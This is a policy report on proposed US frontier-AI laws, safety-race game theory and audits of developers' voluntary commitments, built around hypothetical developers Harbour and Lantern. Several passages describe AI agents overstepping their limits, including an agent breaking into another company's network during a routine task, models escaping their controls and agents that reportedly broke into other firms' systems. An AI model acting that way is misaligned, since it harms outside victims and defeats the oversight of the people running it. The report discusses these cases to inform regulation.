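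| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced, 16 October 2026 | Frontier developers | Developer tests its models; evaluators registered with Commerce assess them | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Overrides certain state laws | CNA |

The last column shows how quickly positions on preemption changed. In July, Trahan accepted the preemption of state rules as a condition of a bipartisan bill. By December, none of the three leading proposals would have overridden a stronger state law, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

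Even the July wording was open to dispute. The text bars states from enforcing the rules it preempts as well as adopting them, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists existing statutes in California, New York and Illinois as targets. But the Foundation for American Innovation, which favours the bill, wrote that FRONTIER would take precedence over "new state laws".

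The proposals also differ on liability. H.R. 9925 gives victims no new right to sue a developer, but it leaves generally applicable state law in place, which should include ordinary negligence claims. The Senate draft would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. That duty would cover dangers the drafters did not foresee, but a developer may not know what it requires until a court or an agency applies it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewing one proposed framework, argues that liability for severe harm would give the other obligations consequences, and that turning the principle into a workable standard is the hardest part.

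These proposals will lapse if the present Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

### Two developers under H.R. 9925

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 as introduced, groups developers by size, and each larger group has all the duties of the smaller ones plus additional duties. Revenue and spending are totaled over the past 36 months and include affiliated companies.

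| Category | Who qualifies | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; send officials a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months; register and pay a fee |
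| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verifier; give it unredacted access; answer its findings and publish them in redacted form |

Suppose Harbour has taken in $6 billion over the past 36 months and spent $12 billion on AI. A smaller rival, Lantern AI, has taken in $900 million and spent $3 billion. Both have begun training models above the 10²⁶ threshold. Harbour is a very large frontier developer and Lantern is a large one.

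Lantern's auditor checks whether Lantern has followed its own framework. If Lantern promised to test each model against ten networks and did so, it passes. Harbour needs the same audit, but its verifier must also judge whether the framework is adequate. The verifier could decide that twenty replica networks are too few, while an auditor under the White House accord need not consider whether the number is sufficient.

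The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, must report at least every six months. It sends each report to Harbour and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so Harbour can't ask for changes before officials see it. Harbour has 14 days to say how it will address any recommended corrections, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether those steps are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Harbour must publish it with sensitive details removed, along with a summary of the findings. Officials can challenge a redaction that looks too broad.

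The bill is less clear about what happens if Harbour refuses to make the corrections. It fines a very large developer for failing to hire a verifier, denying the verifier access or misleading officials, but does not list ignoring the verifier's advice as a violation. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Without such rules, Harbour could publish the bad report, decline to act and risk its reputation, unless the danger is serious enough for an emergency order.

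Fines can reach $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting a full year could bring fines of up to $365 million, about 9% of Harbour's average yearly AI spending but more than a third of Lantern's. Harbour would probably worry more about an injunction than a fine, because a court could order it to comply no matter how much it was willing to pay. The Attorney General can seek an injunction, as can state attorneys general who have opted in to receive reports.

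The size limits leave gaps. The requirements apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and the spending tests, so a laboratory that had spent $30 billion but earned only $3 billion would not need a verifier. One that had spent the same amount and sold nothing would not need a safety framework either. The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but can't lower them, so if engineers find ways to train dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law. The capability test in the June 2026 order avoids that problem.

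The bill also leaves unclear whether developers must report some harms that fall short of a catastrophe. A "critical safety incident" includes the theft of model weights and any harm caused by a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Suppose Harbour's agent breaks into another company's network during a routine task and does $2 million of damage. Harbour would have to report the break-in if it counted as "loss of control", but the bill does not define that phrase. Harbour's lawyers could argue that staff shut the agent down within an hour and never lost control of it. The revised bill's expanded reporting may be meant to cover such cases, which alarmed Congress over the summer.

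The duties would take effect slowly. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, officials would have until 28 August to issue the main rules, and both companies would need their frameworks, audits and registrations by 1 March 2028. Harbour's duty to retain a verifier would begin a year after officials first licensed one with room for clients. If they licensed one on 1 December 2027, the duty would begin on 1 December 2028, 21 months after the bill became law.

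### The power to stop a model

Under H.R. 9925, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that finds such a risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Harbour on 1 March. Normally Harbour would already have had notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip that step if the danger is too imminent. Harbour has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule on the request within 30 days. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, so the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings by then to keep the model off the market. A final order issued that day would last until 14 July, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time,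 with new findings for each renewal.

Before the final order, the courts can hear only constitutional claims. Harbour could therefore be shut down for up to 45 days without ordinary judicial review. If all its sales, which average $2 billion a year, depended on the model, the shutdown would cost it nearly $250 million in revenue. Defying the order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

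Anthropic's draft gives this decision to a judge. CNA reports that the Commerce Department could ask the federal district court in Washington to halt a model, and that the text forbids any other agency or officer from doing so. The danger would have to be about as large as in FRONTIER. A judge is harder for a president to pressure than a cabinet secretary, but may need days of evidence about a technology few judges know.

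Reactions to the draft show how much depends on trust in the executive branch. thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused the company of caring more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. The same post quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who also thought the draft weaker than FRONTIER on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, but granted that these are the powers a president hostile to one company could most easily abuse. Anthropic has some reason to fear such abuse, since the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

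FRONTIER's sponsors tried to limit abuse by making the emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still use export controls to keep a model out of foreign hands, as long as the official did not rely on that risk to justify the restriction.

### Licensing and private verification

Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. FRONTIER as introduced would let a developer release the model unless the Secretary stops it.

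The difference between H.R. 9925 and a licence matters most while the evidence about a model's risks is uncertain. Suppose Harbour finishes a model on 1 March and nobody knows whether it could help an amateur make a pathogen. Under H.R. 9925, Harbour can publish its report, release the model that day and hear from its verifier in August. Under a licence, Harbour must wait for the regulator's approval. If that takes 90 days and the model is harmless, customers lose three months of use. If the model is dangerous, the delay may have prevented a disaster that no later order could undo, particularly if Harbour had planned to publish the weights.

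Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have already proposed government testing before release. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to an Energy Department programme before bringing them to market. Hashim and colleagues suggest that MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That may fairly describe how officials have behaved, but the June order rules out mandatory licensing under its own terms.

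Under private verification, the government licenses assessors, who examine the companies, and can revoke their licences. The main champion of this approach is Fathom, the nonprofit that developed it, which takes no corporate donations. Capitol Releases quotes Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, in favour of "a competitive market of independent verifiers" because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. Under FRONTIER, which reflects that argument, licence applicants propose their own tests and explain how they will keep them current, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods have become obsolete.

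The market for private verifiers may not be very competitive. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, at this scale, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. If each laboratory retains one verifier, at most five verifiers can have a main client at any time, and one that loses a client loses a fifth of the market. This discourages verifiers from reporting bad results, though the risk of losing their licence encourages them to do so. This report later discusses experiments on what makes auditors independent.

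A third arrangement would put outsiders inside the companies permanently. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for independent monitors to evaluate and report risks from within, and for a law requiring them at every developer. A monitor on site may notice that staff skipped a test, which a verifier who reads documents twice a year could miss. Monitors would still need an official with the power to act on what they find.

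### Limits on the growth of capabilities

Most of these rules concern whether a particular model is safe enough. The SAFE draft would also let the government limit how far or how fast capabilities grow. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "pacing" for a closely related idea, which means moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction.

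Harbour's current model broke into seven of the twenty replica networks. A bound on growth in capability might forbid a successor that can break into more than ten until the company has shown that its monitoring works. The rule could apply even if Harbour meant to use the successor only for its own research, because an unreleased model can still escape its controls, be stolen or speed up work on the next model.

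Such a bound is hard to enforce because developers can't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Harbour might aim for nine networks and get fourteen. The regulator would then have to decide whether to order the model locked away or deleted, or allow it under stricter conditions. Officials could reduce the problem by requiring tests at intervals during training, but only if those tests measured the right skills.

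A waiting period is cruder but easier to check, because inspectors can count days without agreeing on how to measure intelligence. On 30 November, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline of possible legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that it includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. But a fixed wait treats small and enormous improvements alike, and a company could use the time to prepare a larger jump.

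A legal limit has two advantages over the voluntary slowdown that the four subscribers are challenging in court. Rivals that obey a statute don't have to agree with one another on pace, so they run much less antitrust risk. They also don't have to trust one another to hold back.

The usual objection is that foreign developers would catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable algorithms to steal. This is probably true of companies that depend heavily on copying, but less so of those that make their own advances. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) focuses instead on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. He rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first.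 Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

Most of SAFE's measures would take effect after an 18-month delay. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027 and the delay began that day, they would take effect on 1 September 2028. A new regulator needs some of that time to hire staff, write rules and build tests. But 18 months is longer than the period between the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the accord of September 2026, in which federal policy changed direction and AI agents broke into other companies' systems. A limit designed for the models of early 2027 may be out of date when it takes effect. Until then, the public would depend mainly on voluntary promises and state law.

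### Scarce assessors and new competitors

A law that requires companies to hire licensed assessors could protect incumbents if assessors are scarce. The largest developers would hire the good ones early, and newcomers would have to wait. Ferguson's complaint about "moat-digging" applies here as much as to an antitrust exemption.

H.R. 9925 addresses part of this objection. Only very large developers need a licensed verifier, so Lantern could grow for years without one. The requirement also doesn't begin until a year after officials have licensed at least one verifier with room for clients, so incumbents don't have to comply either if no verifier qualifies.

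But the protection is weaker for a company that grows into the top category later. It has 90 days to retain a verifier. Suppose two firms hold licences, each with enough staff for three developers, and all six places are taken when Lantern's spending passes $10 billion. Lantern could owe up to $1 million a day for not having a verifier, even though none is available. Officials could license more firms or raise the thresholds, but both take time, and Lantern's rivals would have no reason to hurry them. Congress could fix this fairly simply by suspending the duty for any developer that has been turned away by every licensed verifier.

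Fixed costs may matter more than the queue. If the yearly compliance audit cost $5 million, it would take 1.5% of the AI budget of a company at the bottom of the large category, which spends about $333 million a year on AI, compared with about 0.1% of Harbour's. That difference is a burden, but it hardly looks decisive beside the cost of chips, which already keeps most newcomers out.

The objection is stronger against licensing. Under MONITOR, developers could not sell an advanced model until evaluators had finished with it, so a shortage of evaluators would delay every release. A three-month wait would hurt a company with one product more than a company that also had income from search or advertising. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that a proposed gate run by CAISI would constrain developers only as far as the agency's capacity allowed, and that the agency would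 need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every release. A licensing law that didn't fund testers could therefore lead to either long delays or approvals without proper testing.

### Regulating without an agreed test of safety

It is much easier to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. If Harbour's model breaks into a replica network, everyone can see that it has the skill. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time.

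Even if Harbour tries its model once on each of the twenty networks and it never gets in, the model may still be able to break into similar networks. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 14% would fail all twenty about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, Harbour would need about 300 failed attempts in a row. Applying these results to real networks also assumes that the replicas resemble them, which nobody can fully verify.

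Officials could enforce much of H.R. 9925 without a measure of safety. They can check whether a developer published a framework, reported a theft of weights within 72 hours or gave its auditor access. Coglianese and Lazer recommended plan-based rules for situations where safety is hard to measure. Some people conclude that Congress should wait for better tests, which would be a good argument against a rule that depended wholly on a test score. The bill's emergency power doesn't require an agreed test either. If published test methods exist, the Secretary must apply them before making a formal finding, but if they don't, the Secretary can act on other evidence.

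The reply works less well for FRONTIER's verifiers, who have to estimate catastrophic risk in order to judge whether benefits outweigh it. Two competent firms could examine Harbour's model, disagree by a factor of 25 about the chance of an attack, and reach opposite conclusions. The bill requires verifiers to disclose their methods and the limits on their access, so a reader could at least see where the disagreement came from, but not which firm is right.

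A licensing regulator would face the same uncertainty with more at stake, because it has to decide before release whether to approve a model. If it demanded proof of safety, it might never approve another advanced model. If it approved every model that its tests did not show to be dangerous, a licence would mean only that the model had passed imperfect tests, but customers might well take it as a guarantee. The regulator could also attach conditions. For example, it could approve Harbour's model for banks and hospitals with close monitoring, but refuse to let the company publish the weights. Such conditions would limit the damage if the tests had missed something, and officials could relax them as evidence from actual use came in.

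## Theory: how rules and rivalry change spending on safety

How much a developer spends on safety depends partly on what it expects its rivals and the government to do. Mathematical models of that decision are useful for working out when a rule would make developers more careful and which facts about the industry affect this, but they can't predict what OpenAI or Google will spend next year.

### A race with one winner

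Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing one.

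Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value to a team of a rival's success depends on a variable that Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

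Suppose Harbour AI and Lantern AI know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. Harbour would like to be completely safe, but Lantern could then win with a safety level just under 0.7. Harbour therefore has to lower its safety until Lantern no longer gains by undercutting it. That level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, or 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. To beat Harbour there, Lantern would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would make winning worth just under 0.3. Letting Harbour win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so Lantern has no reason to undercut it, and Harbour wins with a 40% chance of disaster.

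If Lantern's capability rises to 0.7, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and Harbour has to cut its safety level to 0.2. The chance of disaster doubles to 80%, although the technology is no more dangerous than before and Harbour's managers care just as much about safety.

More rivals can lower safety too. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. A small cut to a team's safety level raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth the team's safety level times enmity. The cut also makes disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n equal teams. The expected gain and loss from a small cut balance at a safety level of μ ÷ (enmity × n), up to the maximum of 1. With μ and enmity both at 0.5, two teams would each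 choose 0.5 and five would each choose 0.2, raising the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

However, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the largest risks, but they are less likely to win when they have many rivals. If μ is 6 instead of 0.5, so that skill matters far more than cutting corners, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five.

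Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams and both variables at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any capabilities, 67% if everyone knows all of them, and 78% if each team knows only its own. A rule that made developers disclose the capabilities of unfinished models could therefore intensify a race. Reports published at release raise less concern, because rivals can already test the model themselves.

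These results depend on first place being worth far more than second. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models, notes that most of them assume a winner-takes-all race, although advanced AI may support several products side by side. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already sell competing models, which doesn't look much like a race for a single prize, though their executives may believe that one lies ahead. The model also assumes that caution takes time. Evidence that developers with close rivals test as thoroughly as those with a comfortable lead, or that thorough testing doesn't delay releases, would count against it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the link between rivalry and risk, but its participants had much less at stake than a company would.

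### Adding a minimum standard

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a regulator, but adding one to the two-company case is simple. Suppose Harbour and Lantern are at 0.8 and 0.5 again, and a law requires both to keep their safety at 0.5 or above. Harbour can now raise its own safety to 0.8, well above the minimum, because Lantern would have to go below 0.5 to beat it. This halves the chance of disaster to 20%. A minimum of 0.3 or less would change nothing, since Lantern had no reason to go below 0.3 anyway.

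If Lantern is abroad and the law binds only Harbour, the same kind of rule can make a disaster more likely.

| Minimum safety level | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Harbour | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 for both | Harbour | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.65 for Harbour only | Lantern | just under 0.35 | 65% |
| 0.8 for Harbour only | Lantern | just under 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 for Harbour only | Lantern | just under 0.7 | 30% |

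The one-sided rule does the most harm when it is just strict enough to make Harbour lose the lead, because Lantern then has to cut its safety sharply to win. A very strict rule is safer than no rule, but only because it lets the foreign company win the race, and few American legislators would vote for that.

The one-sided cases assume that Lantern's capability stays the same whatever happens to Harbour. Lifland and colleagues dispute this for China, whose developers learn from American models. If slower American progress left Lantern at 0.3 while Harbour stayed at 0.8, the gap would be 0.5 and Harbour could win with complete safety. The case against acting alone is therefore much weaker if Chinese developers slow down when American ones do.

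### When a fine changes the decision

A minimum standard only has these effects if companies obey it. If a company's only reason to obey is fear of a fine, it will do so when:

chance of detection × fine > cost of complying

The cost of complying includes whatever the company loses by falling behind its rivals, so a close race makes any given fine less effective.

The table below applies this condition to two maximum fines. One is $1 million, the kind of limit found in state law. The other is 3% of yearly turnover, as in European law, or $1.8 billion for a company with a turnover of $60 billion. The compliance costs are invented.

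| Cost of complying | Example | Chance of detection needed with a $1 million fine | Chance of detection needed with a $1.8 billion fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | Writing a report on a new model | 20% | 0.01% |
| $20 million | Storing model weights more securely | Even 100% is not enough | 1.1% |
| $500 million | Delaying a major release by some months | Even 100% is not enough | 28% |
| $3 billion | Abandoning a model | Even 100% is not enough | Even 100% is not enough |

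The smaller fine could persuade a company to file its paperwork but not to delay a profitable model. H.R. 9925 would partly solve this with its daily fines, which grow for as long as a violation lasts. Fines based on turnover have a different weakness, which is that a small company would pay little even if its model were as dangerous as a much larger company's. Lantern's turnover is about $300 million a year, so a 3% fine would be only $9 million.

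Doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine. This matters most for breaches that outsiders can't see. If officials would discover a skipped test only one time in 100, a $1.8 billion fine deters the company only when skipping the test saves less than $18 million. Auditors and whistleblower protection may therefore improve compliance with this kind of rule more than a larger fine would.

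The condition assumes that a company is a single decision-maker that cares only about expected cost. If companies regularly obeyed expensive rules backed by trivial fines, that would be evidence against it. They could easily do so, because managers also worry about lawsuits, government contracts and staff resignations, and many don't want to break the law. Economists can add those concerns to the penalty, but if they count everything a company dislikes, the condition fits almost any behaviour and so predicts very little.

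### Effort to avoid a law

A company may also spend money on safety to discourage legislators from passing a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, extended the economic theory of regulation to cover this. In their model, consumers who want a law face the cost of political action. Firms can deter them by voluntarily restraining themselves, because consumers would then gain less from a law.

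Suppose a law would require ten units of safety effort, each worth $5 million to the public, and campaigning for it would cost $30 million. Without any voluntary effort, the campaigners would spend $30 million to gain the public $50 million, so they go ahead. If developers volunteer four units, the law would add only six, worth $30 million. That only equals the cost of the campaign, so it is no longer worthwhile. The public gets four units, and the developers avoid the other six.

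If the president then promises to veto any such law, the cost of a successful campaign might rise to $45 million, and developers would need to volunteer only one unit. Above $50 million, they could stop altogether. If an election lowered the cost to $20 million, they would need to volunteer six units. Their effort could change in all these ways even if their own view of the danger stayed the same.

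Effort may not fall immediately when the threat recedes. Harbour would probably keep secure storage that it had already paid for, but it might let an audit contract lapse or hire fewer testers. The effect should therefore be easier to see in yearly spending than in equipment. Each developer would also prefer the others to do the work, because avoiding a law benefits them all. A joint promise reduces this problem, but a company that doesn't join still benefits.

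Maxwell and colleagues found support for their theory in data on toxic chemical releases (a later section discusses such tests in other industries). But a voluntary agreement doesn't always mean that firms feared a law. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) presents a model in which governments may turn to weak voluntary agreements because political opposition rules out stronger measures. The White House accord could fit either account, because its text raises the prospect of legislation, but Trump opposed such legislation.

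If the threat theory is right, spending on safety should rise and fall with the prospect of binding rules. Steady spending through 2025, when binding federal rules became less likely, would count against the theory unless state laws or lawsuits had become the main threat. Innes and Sam (2008) list other motives for voluntary environmental effort, including avoiding liability, preventing boycotts and attracting fewer inspections. A company might also hope to bring about tighter standards that raise its rivals' costs. Such a company would welcome regulation, whereas one motivated by the threat of regulation would try to prevent it. Sam Altman's support for federal safety requirements therefore fits the threat theory poorly, though public support is easy to give.

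### How a weak rule can lower safety

A company might also want regulation because it depends on another company's work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer sets the product's initial level of safety, and the second company can raise it. They share the revenue, which grows with the product's final safety. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

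In Laufer and colleagues' simplest example, the two companies reach a safety level of 0.50 without regulation. If a regulator then requires at least 0.49 from the second company only, safety falls to 0.49. The companies in the example bargain over revenue, but the reason safety falls is easier to see if they split it evenly. Without the rule, each company adds 0.25 and earns 0.1875. If the developer did nothing, the second company would still add only 0.25, and both would lose revenue. Under the rule, the second company has to reach 0.49 even if the developer adds nothing. The developer can therefore spend nothing on safety and still collect half the revenue. Its profit rises to 0.245, while the second company's falls to about 0.005.

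The loss of safety is tiny in this example but can be much larger. With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 also lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.38 would lower it by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing. A minimum at or above the unregulated level of 0.5 cannot reduce safety, although a very high one could drive both companies out of the market.

Rules for both companies work better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the second company must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it would without any rule. An informal promise wouldn't achieve this, because once the developer had paid for its share, the second company would earn more by adding less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms openly call for regulation.

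The backfiring theorem applies to a minimum imposed only on the second company, so this model is not an argument against every weak rule. The FRONTIER Act and the other bills in Congress mainly bind developers. The theorem is more relevant to a policy that leaves developers unregulated and relies on bank or hospital regulators to control how their industries use AI.

The model also assumes that the second company can make up for the developer's neglect. This is reasonable for a filter that stops a medical chatbot from giving bad advice, but a hospital can't stop someone from stealing the model's weights from the developer's servers. If developers spent as much on safety after their customers came under a new rule, the backfiring effect would look less important. They might even spend more if customers demanded safer models.

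### Races in which rules help or hurt

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies of more successful players instead of calculating the best response. In the model, developers race through a series of steps towards a large prize. Those that act safely pay a cost at each step and move more slowly. Those that act unsafely risk a setback that wipes out their gains, and may be found out and lose that step's income.

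Suppose the prize is worth 100, two developers split it if they finish together, and an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. If the race is short, the prize matters far more than income earned during the race. The table gives each developer's average return over the time a safe developer needs to finish. A safe developer facing an unsafe one gets almost nothing.

| Chance of a setback if unsafe | Each return if both are safe | Each return if both are unsafe | Return from being unsafe against a safe rival | Behaviour that spreads | Effect of requiring safety |
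|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe | Lowers returns |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 | Unsafe | Raises returns |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Safe | None |

A rule is only useful in the middle case, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. There, each developer gains by cutting corners on safety, but both end up worse off if both do it. At this speed, the zone covers setback chances from about 33% to 78%. The lower limit is 1 − 1/s and the upper limit is 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one. The upper limit rises with more developers in the race, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

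In a long race, income earned during the race matters more than the prize at the end, and safe behaviour usually spreads without a rule. Han and colleagues find that developers may then be too cautious. In some cases with a low risk of setbacks, less monitoring would raise their average return. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends the model to companies with unequal influence. The need for intervention still depends on the risk of a setback in short races and on monitoring in long ones.

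The conclusion that rules can hurt depends on counting only the losses of those in the race. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average return to the developers, and even when they let the damage from a setback spread, it reaches only other participants. In the 20% case, two unsafe developers earn 120 between them instead of 100. If their race also carried a one-in-five chance of doing 200 worth of damage to the public, the expected loss would be 40, twice the developers' gain of 20.

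*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* offers some support for concentrating on developers, arguing that many of the most severe risks may fall first on them and their immediate users. That might be true if a model escaped control inside its developer's own network, but it is much less likely if someone used a model to make a pathogen or attack a power company. Han and colleagues' case against regulating when risk is low becomes weaker as AI incidents harm outsiders more often.

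Officials would also struggle to tell which zone they were in, because they may not know how dangerous a technology is until many people use it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a model meant to avoid this problem, in which developers choose whether to promise to act safely. The agreement takes effect only if both sides join. A developer that joins and then breaks its promise is slowed down as a penalty, while developers that never promised remain free to take risks.

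When the risk is low, this works better than punishing all unsafe behaviour, because developers can openly stay out and innovate. It also reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone. Developers that keep their promises act safely only with partners that have made the same promise, so those that stay out gain no advantage over them.

However, the result gives little support to promises like those in the White House accord, which carry no penalty of their own and don't depend on whether a rival joins. In the model, some developers break their promises if punishment is weak or harms the punisher too much. If real developers could break their promises without being caught or losing anything, the model would give no reason to expect commitments to improve safety.

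Evolutionary models also assume that payoffs determine which behaviour spreads. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared such a model with the choices of Qwen, an AI language model. The evolutionary model predicted unsafe choices 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% of the time at low, medium and high risk. Qwen made no unsafe choices at any of these levels when the story was about technology, but it made them up to about 33% of the time when the same payoffs were presented in other stories. Qwen's choices are not a direct test of the theory and are weak evidence of how executives would behave. But if executives also respond to how people describe a race, changing the payoffs with a fine may have less effect than the models predict.

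### The case for lighter rules

The same models can be used to argue for lighter regulation, because rules can cause delay. In the earlier example, Harbour's next model would bring benefits worth $10 billion a year and might contribute to an attack costing $500 billion. A 90-day wait would cost about $2.5 billion in benefits, so it would be justified only if it reduced the chance of an attack by at least half a percentage point. If the chance was only one in 1,000 to begin with, even removing it would not justify the delay. If it was one in 40, reducing it by a fifth would be enough.

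A delay can also postpone learning, because developers and officials may discover a model's weaknesses only when people use it. Keeping it off the market could therefore leave everyone less prepared for the next model. This argument is good when mistakes are small and reversible, but much weaker when the first serious failure could be a catastrophe. Even then, a limited release would provide some of the learning.

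Han and colleagues also mention the burden on start-ups. But in the race model, having fewer competitors often reduces the pressure to cut corners on safety. Someone who opposes a rule because it creates barriers to entry therefore has to show that the loss of competition matters more than any gain in safety. There would be no such gain if the remaining companies raced just as hard.

Foreign competition is a stronger objection to a rule that would make American developers lose their lead but wouldn't apply to their foreign rivals. Congress could partly address this by applying the same minimum safety standard to any company that sells models in the United States, including foreign ones. But a foreign developer that was racing for military advantage, or that published its weights for anyone to download, might not care about losing access to the American market.

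## Audits of whether developers kept their promises

If voluntary promises make developers more careful, the companies that signed them should at least be keeping them. Several groups of researchers have checked whether they are, mostly by reading what the companies publish about themselves.

### The White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count.

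The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, ahead of Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Amazon and Meta had 20 each, and Apple came last with four. The table shows the share of points earned for each promise by the four developers that also signed the White House accord in 2026, and the average for all 16 companies.

| Promise | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Average of all 16 |
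|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 100% | 86% | 71% | 71% | 64% |
| Research social risks | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 100% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 53% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 100% | 67% | 67% | 100% | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 0% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
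| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 67% | 33% | 0% | 67% | 23% |

Companies scored best on promises that were easy to keep or good for business. All 16 described what their models can do, which customers want to know anyway. All 16 earned a point for joining a forum on safety because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, which they did through their testing agreements with the institute. They were also the only two that showed they had tested for every danger on the White House's list. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

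The high score for marking AI-generated content is misleading, because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks by default. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Without those four indicators, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%.

### How a grader awards a point

The promise to protect model weights includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To earn this point, a company had to show that it restricted access to authorized staff and that the restriction applied specifically to weights, since controls on data or code were not enough.

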